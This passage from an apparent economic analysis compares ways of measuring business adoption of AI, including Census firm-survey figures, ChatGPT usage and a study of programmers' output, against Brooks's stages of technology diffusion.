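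Brooks, however, attributes the delay to businesses, saying that some wait to see how others get on and others do not want to change how they work. Counting ChatGPT users does not measure change in businesses, because someone who asks it for a recipe every week has not reorganised anything. The share of American firms that use AI is a closer measure. It rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50 percent in 2031 and 80 percent in 2036, about 14 years after ChatGPT came out. That would be faster than Brooks expects, though far slower than ChatGPT's own growth. These dates are rough, because new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate. A firm can also answer yes to the Census question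 while doing nearly all its work as before.

Programmers took up AI earlier than most people, so their results may be a preview of what others will see. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in software releases, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. The study measures the results of adoption rather than its extent, so it bears more on Brooks's fourth stage, in which a technology reshapes the economy. It supports him there, because a widely used tool can still change much less than the activity around it suggests.

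Of the three measures, the survey of firms comes closest to what Brooks means by deployment, but it would need a question about how much of a firm's work depends on AI. A company that could not process its orders if the model went down for a day has deployed it in his sense, while a company whose staff would just write their own emails during the outage has not.
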